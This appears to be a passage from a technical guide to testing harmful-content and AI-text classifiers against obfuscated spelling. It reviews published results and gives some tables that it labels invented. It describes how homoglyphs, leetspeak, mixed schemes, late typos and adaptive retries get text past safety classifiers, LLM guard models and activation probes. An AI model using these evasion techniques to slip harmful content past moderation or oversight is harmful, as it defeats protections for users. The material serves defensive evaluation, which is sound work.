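Some of the weak scores have little to do with homoglyphs. Six of the entries caught less than half of the machine-written text even without an attack. Others were not trained on the attacks, including two from one team that scored 3.0% and 3.6%. Counting only the best overall entry from each of the nine teams raises the average on homoglyphs to about 63%.

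The attacks, which come from the benchmark *RAID* (2024), also differed in strength. The homoglyph attack made every possible change, whereas the misspelling attack made 20% of its possible changes and the capitalisation attack 5%. A lighter homoglyph attack might not have come last.

The two winning teams, Leidos and Pangram, each reached 97.7% overall. That figure appears to be an average over the 11 attacks and the unaltered text, since averaging them reproduces both teams' totals. Homoglyphs would then make up a twelfth of the score, and a detector that caught none of the homoglyph text and 99% of everything else would have scored about 91%. Both winners caught most of the homoglyph text, with Leidos at 97.3% and Pangram at 91.9%.

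They used different methods. Pangram fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter language model. According to the organisers' slides from GenAI Content Detection, it first cleaned the input by removing zero-width characters, converting Unicode characters and lowercasing the text. It then found the 50,000 examples in the competition data on which the model made the largest errors, and trained again with those included.

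Leidos used a much smaller model, a compact version of RoBERTa, and Dugan and colleagues mention no clean-up step. The winning version was trained to distinguish several classes of text, with extra weight on the rarer ones. The team's three other versions differed only in whether they used two classes or several and whether they weighted them, yet their scores on homoglyphs ranged from 86.1% to 94.7%. Pangram, which deletes zero-width characters, predictably did better on them, scoring 99.3% against Leidos's 92.7%.

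The organisers commented that homoglyphs remain difficult without preprocessing or normalisation. Leidos's result is hard to reconcile with that comment, unless its system included a step that the organisers' description leaves out. The result suggests that a model can learn a known substitution table well from examples, though most entrants' models didn't.

A detector can score well on homoglyph text without recovering the original letters. One RoBERTa entry caught 81.3% of unaltered machine-written text but 90.4% of the homoglyph text and 100% of the text with zero-width characters. Recovering the letters could at best match the score on unaltered text, so the detector must have treated the odd characters themselves as a sign of machine writing.

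With small changes, the same code could test new tables. The organisers could give entrants half of each letter's look-alikes and keep the other half for the final test, then report the scores for the two halves separately. They would need to alter the human-written texts in the same way before setting the thresholds, so that odd characters alone couldn't raise the detection rate.

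## Testing mixtures and spellings written by people

Most tests so far alter each message with a single scheme, but an abuser can combine several. One word can contain a digit, a pair of swapped letters and a stray full stop. People also invent spellings that none of the training schemes would produce. A classifier that does well on each trained scheme separately can do badly on both mixtures and invented spellings.

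### Why familiar schemes can fail together

Two schemes can defeat a classifier together simply because their effects add up. Suppose "what a pathetic idiot" scores 3 points above the threshold for flagging, and leetspeak and letter swaps each lower its score by 2 points. Either scheme alone leaves the score 1 point above the threshold, so the classifier still flags the message, but using both puts it 1 point below. Testing the schemes separately wouldn't reveal how little margin was left.

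Combining two schemes can also make a word inherently harder to recognise. In "1diot", the remaining letters are in their usual places, which helps to identify the 1. In "idoit", the order is wrong but all the letters are there. Both clues are weaker in "1doit", and the tokeniser may also split it into pieces that neither scheme produced in training.

To separate these explanations, a tester needs a control with the same number of edits from one scheme. The results below are invented.

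| Edits in each informative word | Message | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| One digit | what a p4thetic 1diot | 93% |
| One swap | what a pahtetic idoit | 92% |
| Two digits | what a p4th3tic 1d1ot | 88% |
| Two swaps | what a pahteitc dioit | 85% |
| One digit and one swap | what a p4htetic 1doit | 70% |

Doubling the edits within a scheme lowers this classifier's score by 5 to 7 points, but mixing the schemes lowers it by more than 20. The combination itself therefore causes errors, and the classifier probably needs mixed examples in training. A score of about 86% on the mixture would instead have suggested that the classifier is sensitive only to the number of edits.

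The order of two schemes can matter too. If a program deletes the vowels of "idiot" and then applies the leetspeak table, the result is "dt", because the table has nothing left to replace. If it applies the table first, the vowels become digits and are not deleted, so the result is "1d10t". The four training families in the recipe above form six pairs, so trying both orders takes twelve tests.

The recipe mixes two families in a quarter of the altered comments, so the classifier would already have trained on most pairs. To test a new combination, the developer has to keep one pair out of training, such as look-alikes combined with reordered letters. The leave-out model then trains on both families but never in the same comment, while the full model also trains on comments that combine them. The transfer gap and recovered share are calculated as before.

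### Two attacks in a row

In *BERT-Defense*, Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021) used an early version of this kind of test. They applied attacks from the Zéroe benchmark to 400 sentences and measured how well different programs restored the originals. Their 19 scenarios included single attacks, two fixed pairs, and attacks drawn at random for each sentence.

Their own program, BERT-Defense, isn't trained on any attacks. It looks for dictionary words within a few edits of each altered word, then uses BERT to judge which ones fit the sentence. They compared it with a spellchecker and with a neural corrector trained on added, deleted and swapped letters and keyboard typos. The table gives MoverScore, which measures how closely the restored sentence matches the original in meaning (higher is better). The numbers in brackets are Zéroe's intensity setting.

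| Attack | BERT-Defense | Spellchecker | Trained corrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes (0.3) | 0.696 | 0.387 | 0.257 |
| Inserted symbols (0.3) | 0.845 | 0.588 | 0.445 |
| Look-alikes, then inserted symbols (0.3 each) | 0.627 | 0.172 | 0.140 |
| One random attack (0.3) | 0.676 | 0.440 | 0.375 |
| Two random attacks (0.3 each) | 0.501 | 0.269 | 0.232 |
| Two random attacks (0.6 each) | 0.257 | 0.120 | 0.104 |

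Inserting symbols into text that already contained look-alike characters lowered BERT-Defense's score only slightly but more than halved the spellchecker's. This difference was not predictable from the single-attack scores. The test didn't control for the number of edits, so part of each drop comes from the text being more heavily altered. Using random pairs of attacks covers many combinations with few tests, but the average score doesn't show which pairs lower scores the most.

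Restoring text is harder than classifying it. Keller and colleagues point out that a classifier may reach the right answer even when part of the input is missing, so these scores don't measure detection rates.

At the highest intensity, some text became unreadable. For example, "China gives us regulators access" became "hainc geive us regulafors essacf", which one person restored as "hain gives us regulators escape".

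### Plotting accuracy against intensity

A classifier can look robust or fragile depending on which single intensity the tester chooses. Plotting the TPR at 1% FPR with, say, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the characters altered is more informative. The chart should also show how many of the messages people can still read, because the results matter only up to roughly the point where people start being unable to read them.

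The horizontal axis should show the share of characters changed, because a tool's setting may measure something else. In Keller and colleagues' phonetic attack, the setting controls how often the program picks unusual spellings of a sound. BERT-Defense's score fell from 0.776 at a setting of 0.1 to 0.437 at 0.5, then only to 0.314 at 0.9. Over the same range, the average number of edits needed to correct its output rose from about 3 to 18 per sentence.

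Even the measured share of letters replaced is a poor guide to readability. In *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) showed crowd workers two altered versions of a word, without the original, and asked which, if either, was more legible. A model that predicted legibility using only the share of letters replaced and how distant the look-alikes were from the original letters had an F1 score of 0.67. A model that processed pictures of the altered and original words reached 0.91.

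A tester therefore can't set one limit on altered letters, such as half, and assume that all text below it is readable. Seth and colleagues found that text altered with VIPER's description-based list became very hard to read at high intensity, which weakens the results at that intensity. Their own method chose look-alikes from over 100 scripts and discarded words that the picture-based model predicted to be illegible. At low intensity, it reduced the accuracy of Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, more than VIPER did. A curve measured with VIPER alone would have overstated Detoxify's robustness.

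Their workers judged single words of at least four letters, without context. People can often read a badly altered word in a sentence, so these judgements probably underestimate how heavily an abuser can alter words and still be understood. A direct check is to have people restore a sample of the test messages at each intensity. The sample should include some unaltered messages, since Keller and colleagues' crowd workers made copying mistakes even on those.

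### Three typos near the end of a message

The position of the edits can matter more than their number. *Latent Undertow* tests this on a probe, a small classifier whose input is a language model's activations, the vectors the model computes for each token. The probe is linear: it classifies the user's message as malicious or benign using a weighted sum, with learned weights, of the numbers in the vector at the end of the message. The language model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the data were 168,440 texts from 29 datasets, about a third of them malicious.

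The researchers altered both malicious and benign test messages with a bundle of up to five small edits:

- change a final question mark to a full stop
- mistype the last word, using a neighbouring key
- mistype a word at least three places earlier
- capitalise a letter just before punctuation
- add or remove a final full stop

Not every edit could be applied to every message, so an average of 3.3 characters changed per message. At a 1% false positive rate (FPR), the probe caught 97.4% of malicious messages without the edits and 85.4% with them. At a 5% FPR, the loss was only 2.8 percentage points, so the measured damage depends heavily on the threshold.

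The paper traces the loss to a brief disturbance in the activations. A typo rotated the vector at the altered token by 43° to 56° on average, compared with a difference of about 35° between the vectors of two unrelated prompts at the end of a message. The effect faded to less than 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens, but most of the bundle's edits are near the end, where the probe reads the activations.

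The researchers tried two remedies that keep the same linear probe. One was augmentation, which applied a random combination of edits to each training text. The other was to add a fixed suffix of about 30 tokens after the user's message and train the probe on the activation at the end of the suffix, where most of the disturbance has faded. The system discards the suffix before the model writes its reply.

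| Probe | Clean messages | With the bundle | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4% | 85.4% | 12.0 points |
| Trained on random combinations | 97.5% | 93.8% | 3.7 points |
| Read after the suffix | 99.3% | 98.7% | 0.6 points |

Augmentation raised the score on the bundle by 8.4 points, recovering about 70% of the original loss. This is evidence about new combinations of edits rather than new families, because training included every type of edit in the bundle and only the position of the earlier typo was new. Even the combination was barely new, since the random draw would have given about one training text in 15 all four types of edit.

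The remaining loss may have little to do with combining edits. After augmentation, the last-word typo, the early capital and the changed full stop each lowered the score by about 2 points when tested alone. The whole bundle lowered it by 3.7 points, less than the sum of the three. Replacing a final full stop with a slash, another edit used in training, alone reduced the score to 93.8%, the same as the bundle. These comparisons are rough because not every edit can be applied to every message.

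The suffix worked better, even though its probe had trained on no typos. Using it doesn't require guessing which spellings people will use, only some distance between the edits and the point where the probe reads. But its advantage was less clear on unfamiliar kinds of text. The researchers also left out one dataset at a time and averaged the results over the seven that contained both malicious and benign messages. In this test, the bundle lowered performance by 4.5 points with the suffix and 3.5 without it. The suffix version still caught more attacks, about 43% against 35%, but both figures are far below the scores in the table.

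A second test put a typo in every second word. The original probe lost 6.9 points, less than it had lost to three or so edits near the end. A probe that averaged information over the whole message lost 0.3 points to the edits near the end and 16.8 to the scattered typos. Plotting the loss against the number of altered characters would be misleading for both probes, so a tester should also vary where the edits go.

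To check that the edits preserved the meaning, the researchers had another language model compare the responses to clean and altered prompts. It classified 94.6% of the 594 pairs across both tests as showing the same understanding of the request. The rate was higher for the bundle than for the scattered typos.

### Spellings collected from real posts

A program's random edits may not resemble what people write. Synthetic noise can help with accidental errors, as Karpukhin and colleagues found in translation, but deliberate respellings follow different patterns. The capitals in "DemocRATs" add an insult, and the repeated letter in "dirrrty" adds emphasis.

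Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, collected such spellings from about 18 million texts in nine datasets, many of them containing abuse. Their method, ANTHRO, works in three steps:

1. Give each word a code for its sound. The code keeps the first letter or two, drops later vowels, represents similar consonants by the same digit, and treats look-alikes such as 0 and o as equal.
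2. Group the words that share a code, such as "democrats" and "demokRATs".
3. For a given word, select the members of its group that are only a few edits away.

This produced over 600,000 real spellings, but they aren't a representative sample of how people respell words. "Gabrage" gets a different code from "garbage" because its consonants are in a different order, and a word split by a space becomes two words. A test built from ANTHRO will therefore contain few letter swaps or inserted spaces, even if people use them often.

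The collected spellings appear in other text much more often than generated ones. Le and colleagues searched 34 million online news comments for respellings of about 3,000 offensive words. They found 55.7% of the spellings collected by ANTHRO, 7.1% of those generated by TextBugger, which imitates typos, and 0.13% of those generated by VIPER.

They then fine-tuned BERT on toxic comments with added human spellings and compared it with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity-scoring service from Google and Jigsaw. On 200 toxic comments, Perspective's reported precision fell from 0.95 to 0.90 when ANTHRO respelled a random 25% of each comment, and to 0.82 at 50%. The augmented BERT stayed fairly steady and outperformed Perspective by 3% to 14%.

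Precision normally means the share of flagged texts that are harmful, which is always 100% if every text is toxic. The figures are therefore probably the share of toxic comments caught, and they don't measure false alarms on respelled harmless comments. The comparison with Perspective also mixes the effect of the added spellings with other differences between the two systems. An ordinary BERT classifier is a better control. It did worse than Perspective, so the added spellings probably helped more than the lead over Perspective suggests.

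It is less clear that the model learned to handle new spellings. Le and colleagues took the training spellings from a collection of 34 million news comments that shared no texts with the collection used for the attack, but different texts can contain the same spellings. The size and description of the training collection suggest that it is the one they had searched earlier, which contained more than half of the attack's spellings of offensive words. If so, the test is closer to one on held-out texts than to one on a held-out scheme. Scoring the model separately on spellings absent from training would show how well it handles new ones.

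Spellings written by people need a readability check too, because a spelling that made sense in its original post may not fit another sentence. *NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2023) used ANTHRO to respell the most influential word in each of 2,120 online comments, then asked crowd workers to judge the results. Removing tasks in which workers couldn't find the altered word left 1,707 comments, of which workers approved 1,339 (78%). They rejected over 30% of the comments with special characters or deleted letters, but only about 11% of those in which capitals spelled out a second word.

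Overall scores on the final test set can also hide large differences between types of spelling. Ye and colleagues found that Google's spelling correction restored 70% of words with repeated letters but only 32% of those with special characters. The free program pyspellchecker restored 54% and 81%, respectively. The two tools' overall scores were similar, at about 76% and 73%, so a different mix of spellings could reverse their ranking.

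### When the attacker can keep trying

A fixed test tries only one or a few spellings of each message, while an abuser can keep trying new ones until one gets past the classifier. If each spelling has a 10% chance of getting through, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 spellings gets through is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰).

Attempts on the same message are rarely independent, since a classifier that recognises one version will often recognise the next. In Khan and P's test of injected sentences, the success rate rose from an average of 18% to 84% with the best of 34 strings, whereas independent attempts would have given over 99%. The gain from trying many versions therefore has to be measured, because it can't be worked out from the average.

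Le and colleagues' results show how much a fixed test can underestimate a classifier's vulnerability. They let an attacker choose among human spellings based on the classifier's responses, and counted how often this turned a correct "harmful" label into a wrong one. Across three tasks, the attack succeeded on 71% to 82% of messages with ordinary BERT, and on 30% to 41% with BERT trained on human spellings. The training roughly halved the success rate, but the attack still often worked on a model that had seemed nearly unaffected by random respelling.

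Much of the gain disappeared when the attacker could also use TextBugger's typos. The attack's success rate against the augmented model rose to 72% on toxic comments and 67% on cyberbullying. A classifier that received only the words' sound codes had resisted the human spellings better, with attack success rates of 2% to 15%, but adding the typos raised these to 86% on toxic comments and 92% on cyberbullying.

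Testing a new model on attacks saved from an earlier one can overstate its robustness. In *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) replaced words in film reviews with synonyms to fool a BERT classifier, whose accuracy on the altered reviews was 3.5%. They then trained the same model again with a different random seed and no defence. The new model's accuracy was 76.6% on the saved attacks, but 1.6% when they ran the attack again on the new model itself.

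The saved reviews were tailored to the first model's mistakes, and the second model made different ones. Si and colleagues found that under fresh attacks on the same reviews, augmentation raised BERT's accuracy only from 1.6% to 3.1%. These attacks changed words rather than characters, so the numbers don't apply to respelling, but saved respelling attacks have the same problem. Messages altered at random don't have this particular problem, because the changes aren't tailored to any model.

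Public examples can also become outdated. In 2022, Ye and colleagues repeated some published attacks on Perspective. An earlier study had reported that changing "idiot" to "idiiot" reduced a comment's toxicity score from 0.84 to 0.20, but in the 2022 test the altered comment scored 0.88. Retesting old examples can't show whether Perspective became better at handling misspellings in general or its developers trained it on examples like these.

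An adaptive test starts after training, when the tester fixes the classifier and its threshold. The tester then gives a search program the same number of attempts against every model and reports the share of messages that get through after, say, 1, 10 and 100 attempts. People should check a sample of the successes, because a search with no readability limit can succeed by making the message illegible. If the developer then trains on those successes, the next test needs a new search. A low success rate is evidence only about that search program and that number of attempts, since a better program might find spellings it missed.

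## Checking that the classifier does not merely flag odd characters

Suppose a filter flags every message that contains an invisible character, a non-Latin letter, or a word that mixes letters with digits or symbols. It would score 100% on a test made up only of obfuscated insults such as "1d10t", "!d!øt" and "idiоt" with a Cyrillic о. It would do equally well on any other obfuscation family that introduces such characters, including families unknown when the rule was written. But it would also flag harmless messages such as "gr8 news, see you 2nite", and every message in Russian.

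The transfer measures don't show whether a classifier merely flags odd characters. If it learns that rule from some obfuscation families, the leave-out and full models both catch everything in the held-out family, so the transfer gap is zero and the recovered share is 100%. Testing on a family that uses only ordinary letters, such as phonetic spellings like "eediot", would expose the rule, but many tests don't include one.

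Setting the threshold at a 1% false-positive rate (FPR) doesn't necessarily expose a classifier that flags every text with odd characters. Unaltered harmless texts rarely contain such characters, so if the tester sets the threshold on them, the classifier produces almost no false positives. Adding a few obfuscated harmless texts isn't enough. If 100 of 10,000 harmless texts are obfuscated, the classifier can flag those 100 and nothing else, and its FPR is still exactly 1%. The tester needs to measure the FPR on obfuscated harmless texts separately.

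### How altering one class teaches the rule

Developers can teach a classifier to flag any text with odd characters by altering only the harmful training texts, as Salman and colleagues did with spam. Their training set had about 21,200 spam messages and 35,800 legitimate ones. Inserting invisible characters into a tenth of the spam gives about 2,100 altered copies, all labelled spam.

A naive Bayes filter multiplies the odds of spam by a factor for each feature it finds. If no legitimate message contains an invisible character, the factor for that feature is about 3,000, even after the usual correction for zero counts. The factor falls to about 1 if the developer also alters a tenth of the legitimate messages, so the feature no longer helps predict the label. BERT works differently, but it can use the same shortcut.

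The study reports no test on obfuscated legitimate messages, although its appendix defines a false positive rate (FPR) for them. On unaltered legitimate messages, full adversarial training raised the FPR from 0.30% to 0.82%, or from 15 to 41 of 5,000. The study gives no separate FPR for the two-attack model, but that model was one of three in an ensemble that flags a message if any member flags it, and the ensemble's FPR was 2.94%. The two-attack model's own FPR on unaltered messages is therefore probably no higher than about 3%, but a classifier that merely flags odd characters could have the same rate.

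The fully trained model probably did treat the alterations themselves as evidence of spam. It caught 97.9% of unaltered spam but a higher share under eight of the nine attacks, including 99.5% with homoglyphs. Recovering the original letters wouldn't explain that increase. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the differences amount to a few messages each and the nine tests reuse the same spam. The two-attack model, by contrast, caught 99.7% of unaltered spam and a smaller share under every attack.

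Training on two attacks raised the share of homoglyph spam caught from 41% to 80%. This transfer result can't show whether the model recognised the words, because the published attack scores would be the same whether it flagged 2% or 80% of legitimate homoglyph messages.

### Testing four versions

To keep the classifier from merely flagging odd characters, the recipe alters harmful and harmless training texts in the same way. Testing for the problem requires a matched set of four texts: a harmful text, its obfuscated copy, a harmless text, and its obfuscated copy. For example, "what a pathetic idiot" and "what a p4th3t1c 1d10t" go with "what a fantastic idea" and "what a f4nt4st1c 1d34".

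The following results are invented, but they show how the four error rates distinguish classifiers that look alike on unaltered text.

| Classifier | FNR, clean | FNR, obfuscated | FPR, clean | FPR, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the altered words | 5% | 8% | 1% | 2% |
| Flags anything odd | 5% | 0% | 1% | 100% |
| Neither reads the words nor reacts to oddness | 5% | 70% | 1% | 1% |

The second classifier looks best when the test includes only obfuscated harmful text. The tester should report both error rates for each scheme, because a classifier may classify leetspeak accurately but flag any text that contains Cyrillic, and an average over schemes would hide this.

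The harmless texts also need to be hard to tell apart from the harmful ones. If they are all about the weather, a classifier can label them harmless from their topic without decoding the altered words. "This traffic is killing me" is a better match for a threat than "what a lovely morning". The obfuscated harmless texts should have as many altered words as the harmful ones, including the words that matter most to the classification, or the false positive rate will look too low.

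### A guard trained on both classes

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, the Russian and English guard model, was trained on obfuscated versions of both harmful and harmless texts, and its published results include false positive and false negative rates for each of eight transformations. The test set pairs harmful requests with harmless ones from the same area, such as fascism and the history of fascism. About 450 harmless and 345 harmful requests each appear in a clean version and eight altered ones.

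Obfuscating 450 harmless requests more than doubled the classifier's FPR on them, from 5.3% to 13.9%. The headline comparison, 1.6% on clean requests against 13.9% on obfuscated ones, exaggerates the increase because the 1.6% covers all 4,234 harmless requests, most of which the developers didn't obfuscate.

| Version of the request | In training | FPR | FNR | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, matched texts | Yes | 5.3% | 4.1% | 3.4 |
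| All lower case | No | 3.3% | 4.6% | 3.5 |
| Inserted symbols | Yes | 8.4% | 9.9% | 2.7 |
| Russian in Latin letters | Yes | 13.1% | 8.1% | 2.5 |
| All capitals | No | 17.3% | 7.0% | 2.4 |
| Replaced symbols | Yes | 12.7% | 12.2% | 2.3 |
| Random capitals | Yes | 19.3% | 13.6% | 2.0 |
| Wrong keyboard layout | Yes | 26.2% | 12.5% | 1.8 |
| Informal rewriting | No | 10.7% | 30.7% | 1.7 |

The last column, calculated from the two error rates, estimates how well the guard tells harmful from harmless requests, wherever its threshold lies. It is a standard measure called d′:

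d′ = z(1 − FNR) − z(FPR),

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. If the scores of harmful and harmless texts follow bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. A classifier that guesses has a d′ of 0.

The guard separates harmful from harmless requests almost equally well under wrong keyboard layout and informal rewriting, but its error rates are very different. It tends to flag harmless requests typed in the wrong layout and to miss harmful ones that were rewritten informally. We would expect this if strange-looking text raised the guard's scores, though informal rewriting may also have lowered them by removing words the guard treats as signs of harm.

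The guard doesn't simply flag odd characters. Its two error rates are close to each other for both inserted and replaced symbols, and only the keyboard swap makes text look odder. Altering both harmful and harmless texts in training may have prevented the shortcut for these symbols, but the developers don't report a version trained with only the harmful texts altered.

The guard missed only 7.0% of harmful requests in all capitals, a form it was not trained on, but it also flagged 17.3% of harmless ones, about three times as many as in the matched clean version. Some of the apparent transfer in the FNR therefore came from the guard flagging more requests in general.

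The developers also trained on leetspeak, zero-width characters and phonetic substitution, but they report no error rates for them. They also did not test obfuscated chatbot replies, where the training data was less balanced. The augmented training data had 1.68 harmful replies for every harmless one, compared with about 0.7 among all training replies. If the guard learned to associate obfuscation with harm, it most likely did so with replies.

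### Trading one error for the other

Changing the training data mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. Under the wrong keyboard layout, the rebalancing doubled the guard's misses and reduced its false positive rate from 35.8% to 26.2%. The separation went from 1.9 to 1.8, so the guard became less likely to flag these requests but no better at distinguishing harmful ones from harmless ones.

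The developers then tried six more rounds of added data. One round, aimed at excessive flagging, reduced the FPR under the wrong layout to 22.2% and the FPR on a public set of difficult harmless prompts from 61% to 20%. But the guard missed 11.6% of a set of obfuscated harmful requests, up from 9.7%, and the developers rejected the change. None of the rounds improved both error rates on obfuscated text.

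The developers considered using a model with 32 billion parameters to label training examples for their guard, which has 0.6 billion. On a subset of test items, the larger model flagged 82.7% of harmless requests typed in the wrong keyboard layout, compared with 25.3% for the guard. Size alone evidently doesn't prevent a model from treating unreadable text as harmful. But all versions of the guard were the same size, so the experiments don't show whether its trade-off comes from the data or from limited capacity.

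The developers built this test set and used it to decide which changes to keep, so the results may be optimistic. They reserved another set until the guard was finished, but every request in it is an attack, so it can't be used to measure an FPR for requests. It also contains 71 harmless chatbot replies, mostly in the style of role-play, and the guard flagged 40 of them (56%), compared with 4.3% of the harmless replies in the development set. None of these replies was obfuscated, but the difference shows how much an FPR can depend on the choice of harmless texts.

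### What the error rates mean when harm is rare

An FPR of 13.9% may sound tolerable beside an FNR of 12.3%, but harmless messages usually far outnumber harmful ones. If π is the share of messages that are harmful, the share of flags that are correct is

precision = (1 − FNR) × π ÷ [(1 − FNR) × π + FPR × (1 − π)].

The table applies this to 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, using the guard's error rates. The last row shows the odd-character rule from the start of this section.

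| Requests | Harmful, flagged | Harmless, flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, all harmless texts | 96 | 158 | 38% |
| Clean, matched texts | 96 | 525 | 15% |
| Obfuscated, average | 88 | 1,376 | 6% |
| Wrong keyboard layout | 88 | 2,594 | 3% |
| Obfuscated, odd-character rule | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |

Precision drops from 38% to 6% partly because of obfuscation and partly because the harmless texts are harder to classify. On matched texts, obfuscation lowers precision from 15% to 6%. At 6% precision, an operator who blocks every flagged obfuscated request blocks about 16 harmless requests for each harmful one.

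These figures assume that obfuscated requests are harmful as rarely as clean ones, which is probably too pessimistic for most kinds of obfuscation. If 10% of obfuscated requests were harmful, 41% of the guard's flags on them would be correct, and if 50% were harmful, 86% would be. The operator has to estimate the share of harmful requests from real traffic, because the test set has a fixed mix of harmful and harmless ones.

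Salman and colleagues made the same kind of calculation for their fully trained spam filter and estimated that 86% of its flags would be correct if 5% of messages were spam. The estimate uses the 0.82% false positive rate measured on unaltered messages, so it doesn't apply to legitimate messages with unusual characters.

### Matched pairs and repeated measurements

*SinoGlyphBench* is a good model for measuring both errors. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted 980 Chinese texts from three existing datasets into harmful ones and ones that don't justify action, including some too ambiguous to judge. They then altered the characters in two ways. Decomposition writes a character's parts separately, so 加 ("add") becomes 力口. Cross-script substitution replaces the parts with look-alikes from other scripts, such as the Japanese カロ.

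For each method, they altered the words that determine the label, the surrounding text, or both. They compared every altered text with its original using the same model, prompt and format. Twelve language models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, judged the texts, giving 176,916 paired comparisons. The models received instructions but no training on these alterations, so the results show the effect of obfuscation, not of training on obfuscated text.

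The FNR rose by 6.1 percentage points and the FPR by 4.7. Of the judgements that were correct on the original text, 75.7% remained correct on the altered text. Overall accuracy fell by only 5.0 points because other judgements changed from wrong to right, which partly offset the new errors.

Altering only the surrounding text raised the FPR by 4.8 points, nearly as much as altering only the decisive words (5.1). The models may have flagged texts because they looked odd, or the changes may have obscured words that made a text harmless, such as those showing that the writer is quoting an insult to criticise it. If odd appearance were the main cause, altering both parts should have raised the FPR further. The published averages imply that altering both raised the FPR by only about 4 points, while the FNR rose by 12.5.

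Wang and colleagues also checked that people could read the alterations. Two annotators, shown 572 altered characters without context, identified 99.1% of them correctly. The labels were less certain, since two annotators had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.33 before discussion, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Matched pairs limit this problem, since a wrong label applies equally to the original and the altered text, but they don't remove it.

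The 176,916 comparisons aren't independent, because each text appears in about 180 of them. If a text is ambiguous, many models may misjudge many versions of it. A clustered bootstrap takes this into account:

1. Draw 980 texts at random from the 980, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Include every comparison for each text drawn, as often as that text was drawn.
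3. Recalculate the error rates from these comparisons.
4. Repeat many times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

This gives an interval of 74.0% to 77.4% for the 75.7% figure, a margin of about 1.7 points either way. Treating the comparisons as independent would have given a margin of only 0.2 or 0.3 points. The interval for the rise in FPR is 3.4 to 6.1 points, so the rise is very unlikely to be due to the choice of texts.

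The same method suits most respelling tests. The 3,599 obfuscated harmless requests in the guard's test are eight versions each of about 450 texts, so a tester should resample the 450 texts and keep each text's versions together. Resampling texts doesn't measure how the results would differ with other models, and twelve models are too few to estimate this precisely. Wang and colleagues therefore also repeated the analysis leaving out one model at a time, and the overall damage remained.

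### When flagging the obfuscation is acceptable

An operator may reasonably want to flag some kinds of obfuscation regardless of what the message says. If an alteration almost never appears in legitimate messages, detecting it is a simple way to find abuse. The precision of such a rule is the share of messages with that alteration that are harmful, so an operator who accepts one wrong flag in ten needs evidence that this share is at least 90%. A zero-width space inside an English word in a text message may well meet this standard, but a digit inside a word almost certainly doesn't.

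Whether a character is suspicious depends as much on its context as on the character itself. Persian spelling uses the zero-width non-joiner, and many emoji, including family emoji, contain zero-width joiners. A Cyrillic letter is ordinary in a Russian word but suspicious in the middle of an English one. A rule based only on the character will mostly penalise people who write in languages other than English.

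An overall FPR can hide this harm. Suppose one in 200 harmless messages is in Persian and a rule flags every Persian message. The overall FPR rises by at most half a percentage point and could stay within a 1% limit, yet Persian speakers can no longer use the service normally. Testers should report the FPR separately for the groups most likely to write in unusual ways.

Wang and colleagues warn against treating irregular-looking text as a sign of harm, and mention dialect, mixed scripts and creative typography as legitimate uses. Flagging such text could also affect people with dyslexia, people who quote abuse to report it, and people who respell words such as "suicide" to discuss their own experiences without triggering a filter. Typing Russian with the keyboard set to English is usually an honest mistake, but the guard flagged about a quarter of the harmless requests written that way.

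Policies differ on whether obfuscation is itself a violation. One of the prompts in *SinoGlyphBench* said that it is not, while the guard's built-in instructions list leetspeak or encoded text "hiding request" as a type of attack. It is unclear whether that rule covers a harmless request in leetspeak. Testers need to decide this before they label the data, or they will count the same flag as correct in one test and as a false alarm in another.

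The harm from a wrong flag also depends on what happens to the flagged message. Sending an unusual message to a moderator delays it, but Salman and colleagues point out that blocking a bank's one-time code can lock someone out of an account. Automatic blocking may therefore need a more precise rule than choosing messages for review.

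## Choosing a defence where training does not transfer

When a classifier trained on obfuscated text misses a scheme left out of its training, the developer can add that scheme to the training data. Salman and colleagues' spam filter caught 99.5% of homoglyph spam once its training included homoglyphs. But this only helps against schemes someone has already noticed. Other defences clean the message before classifying it, give the classifier a different kind of input, or combine several classifiers. They differ mainly in how much the developer must know about the scheme beforehand.

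| Defence | What it needs in advance |
|---|---|
| Augmentation | Examples of the scheme, or of a similar one |
| Look-alike table | Every character the scheme uses, and the letter it replaces |
| Language model as corrector | A model that knows the characters or can guess the word from context |
| Visual input | Replacements that look like the original letters |
| Rewriting model | Altered text of some kind to train on |
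| Ensemble | At least one member that withstands the scheme |
| Token-based detection | A scheme that breaks words into unusually short tokens |

These defences need the same held-out tests as augmentation. A look-alike table should face characters that its author didn't list, and a detector's threshold should come from data that doesn't include the tested scheme. For a defence that cleans the text in front of an unchanged classifier, a simple measure is

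damage undone = (D − A) ÷ (U − A),

where U is the classifier's score on unaltered text, A its score on altered text, and D its score on altered text after cleaning. If these are 90%, 40% and 80%, the defence has undone 80% of the damage.

### What Unicode normalisation leaves alone

Unicode often allows several ways to store the same text, and each of its standard normalisation forms converts them to one. NFC combines a letter and a separate accent into a single character where one exists, and NFD splits such characters into a letter and an accent. NFKC and NFKD also replace stylistic variants, such as bold mathematical letters, with ordinary ones.

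| Character | NFC | NFKC | NFKD, then deleting accents | Look-alike table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i followed by a separate diaeresis | ï | ï | i | i |
| 𝐢 (mathematical bold) | 𝐢 | i | i | i |
| Cyrillic а (U+0430) | U+0430 | U+0430 | U+0430 | a |
| ø | ø | ø | ø | o |
| Leetspeak 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | i or l |
| Zero-width space | Stays | Stays | Stays | Deleted |

The last column applies only if the table lists the character. None of the standard normalization forms changes a Cyrillic а, because Unicode defines it as a separate letter, not a variant of Latin a. If NFKC merged the two, it would corrupt ordinary Russian text.

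Cooper and colleagues confirmed this on 28,746 tweets in which they had replaced words with homoglyph spellings from real posts. The cosine similarity between each altered tweet and its original averaged 0.64 with no correction, 0.64 after NFC and 0.62 after NFKD.

### A hand-written normaliser

The Adversarial Text Normalizer, which Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov (2022) describe in *Adversarial Text Normalization*, adds rules for specific kinds of obfuscation:

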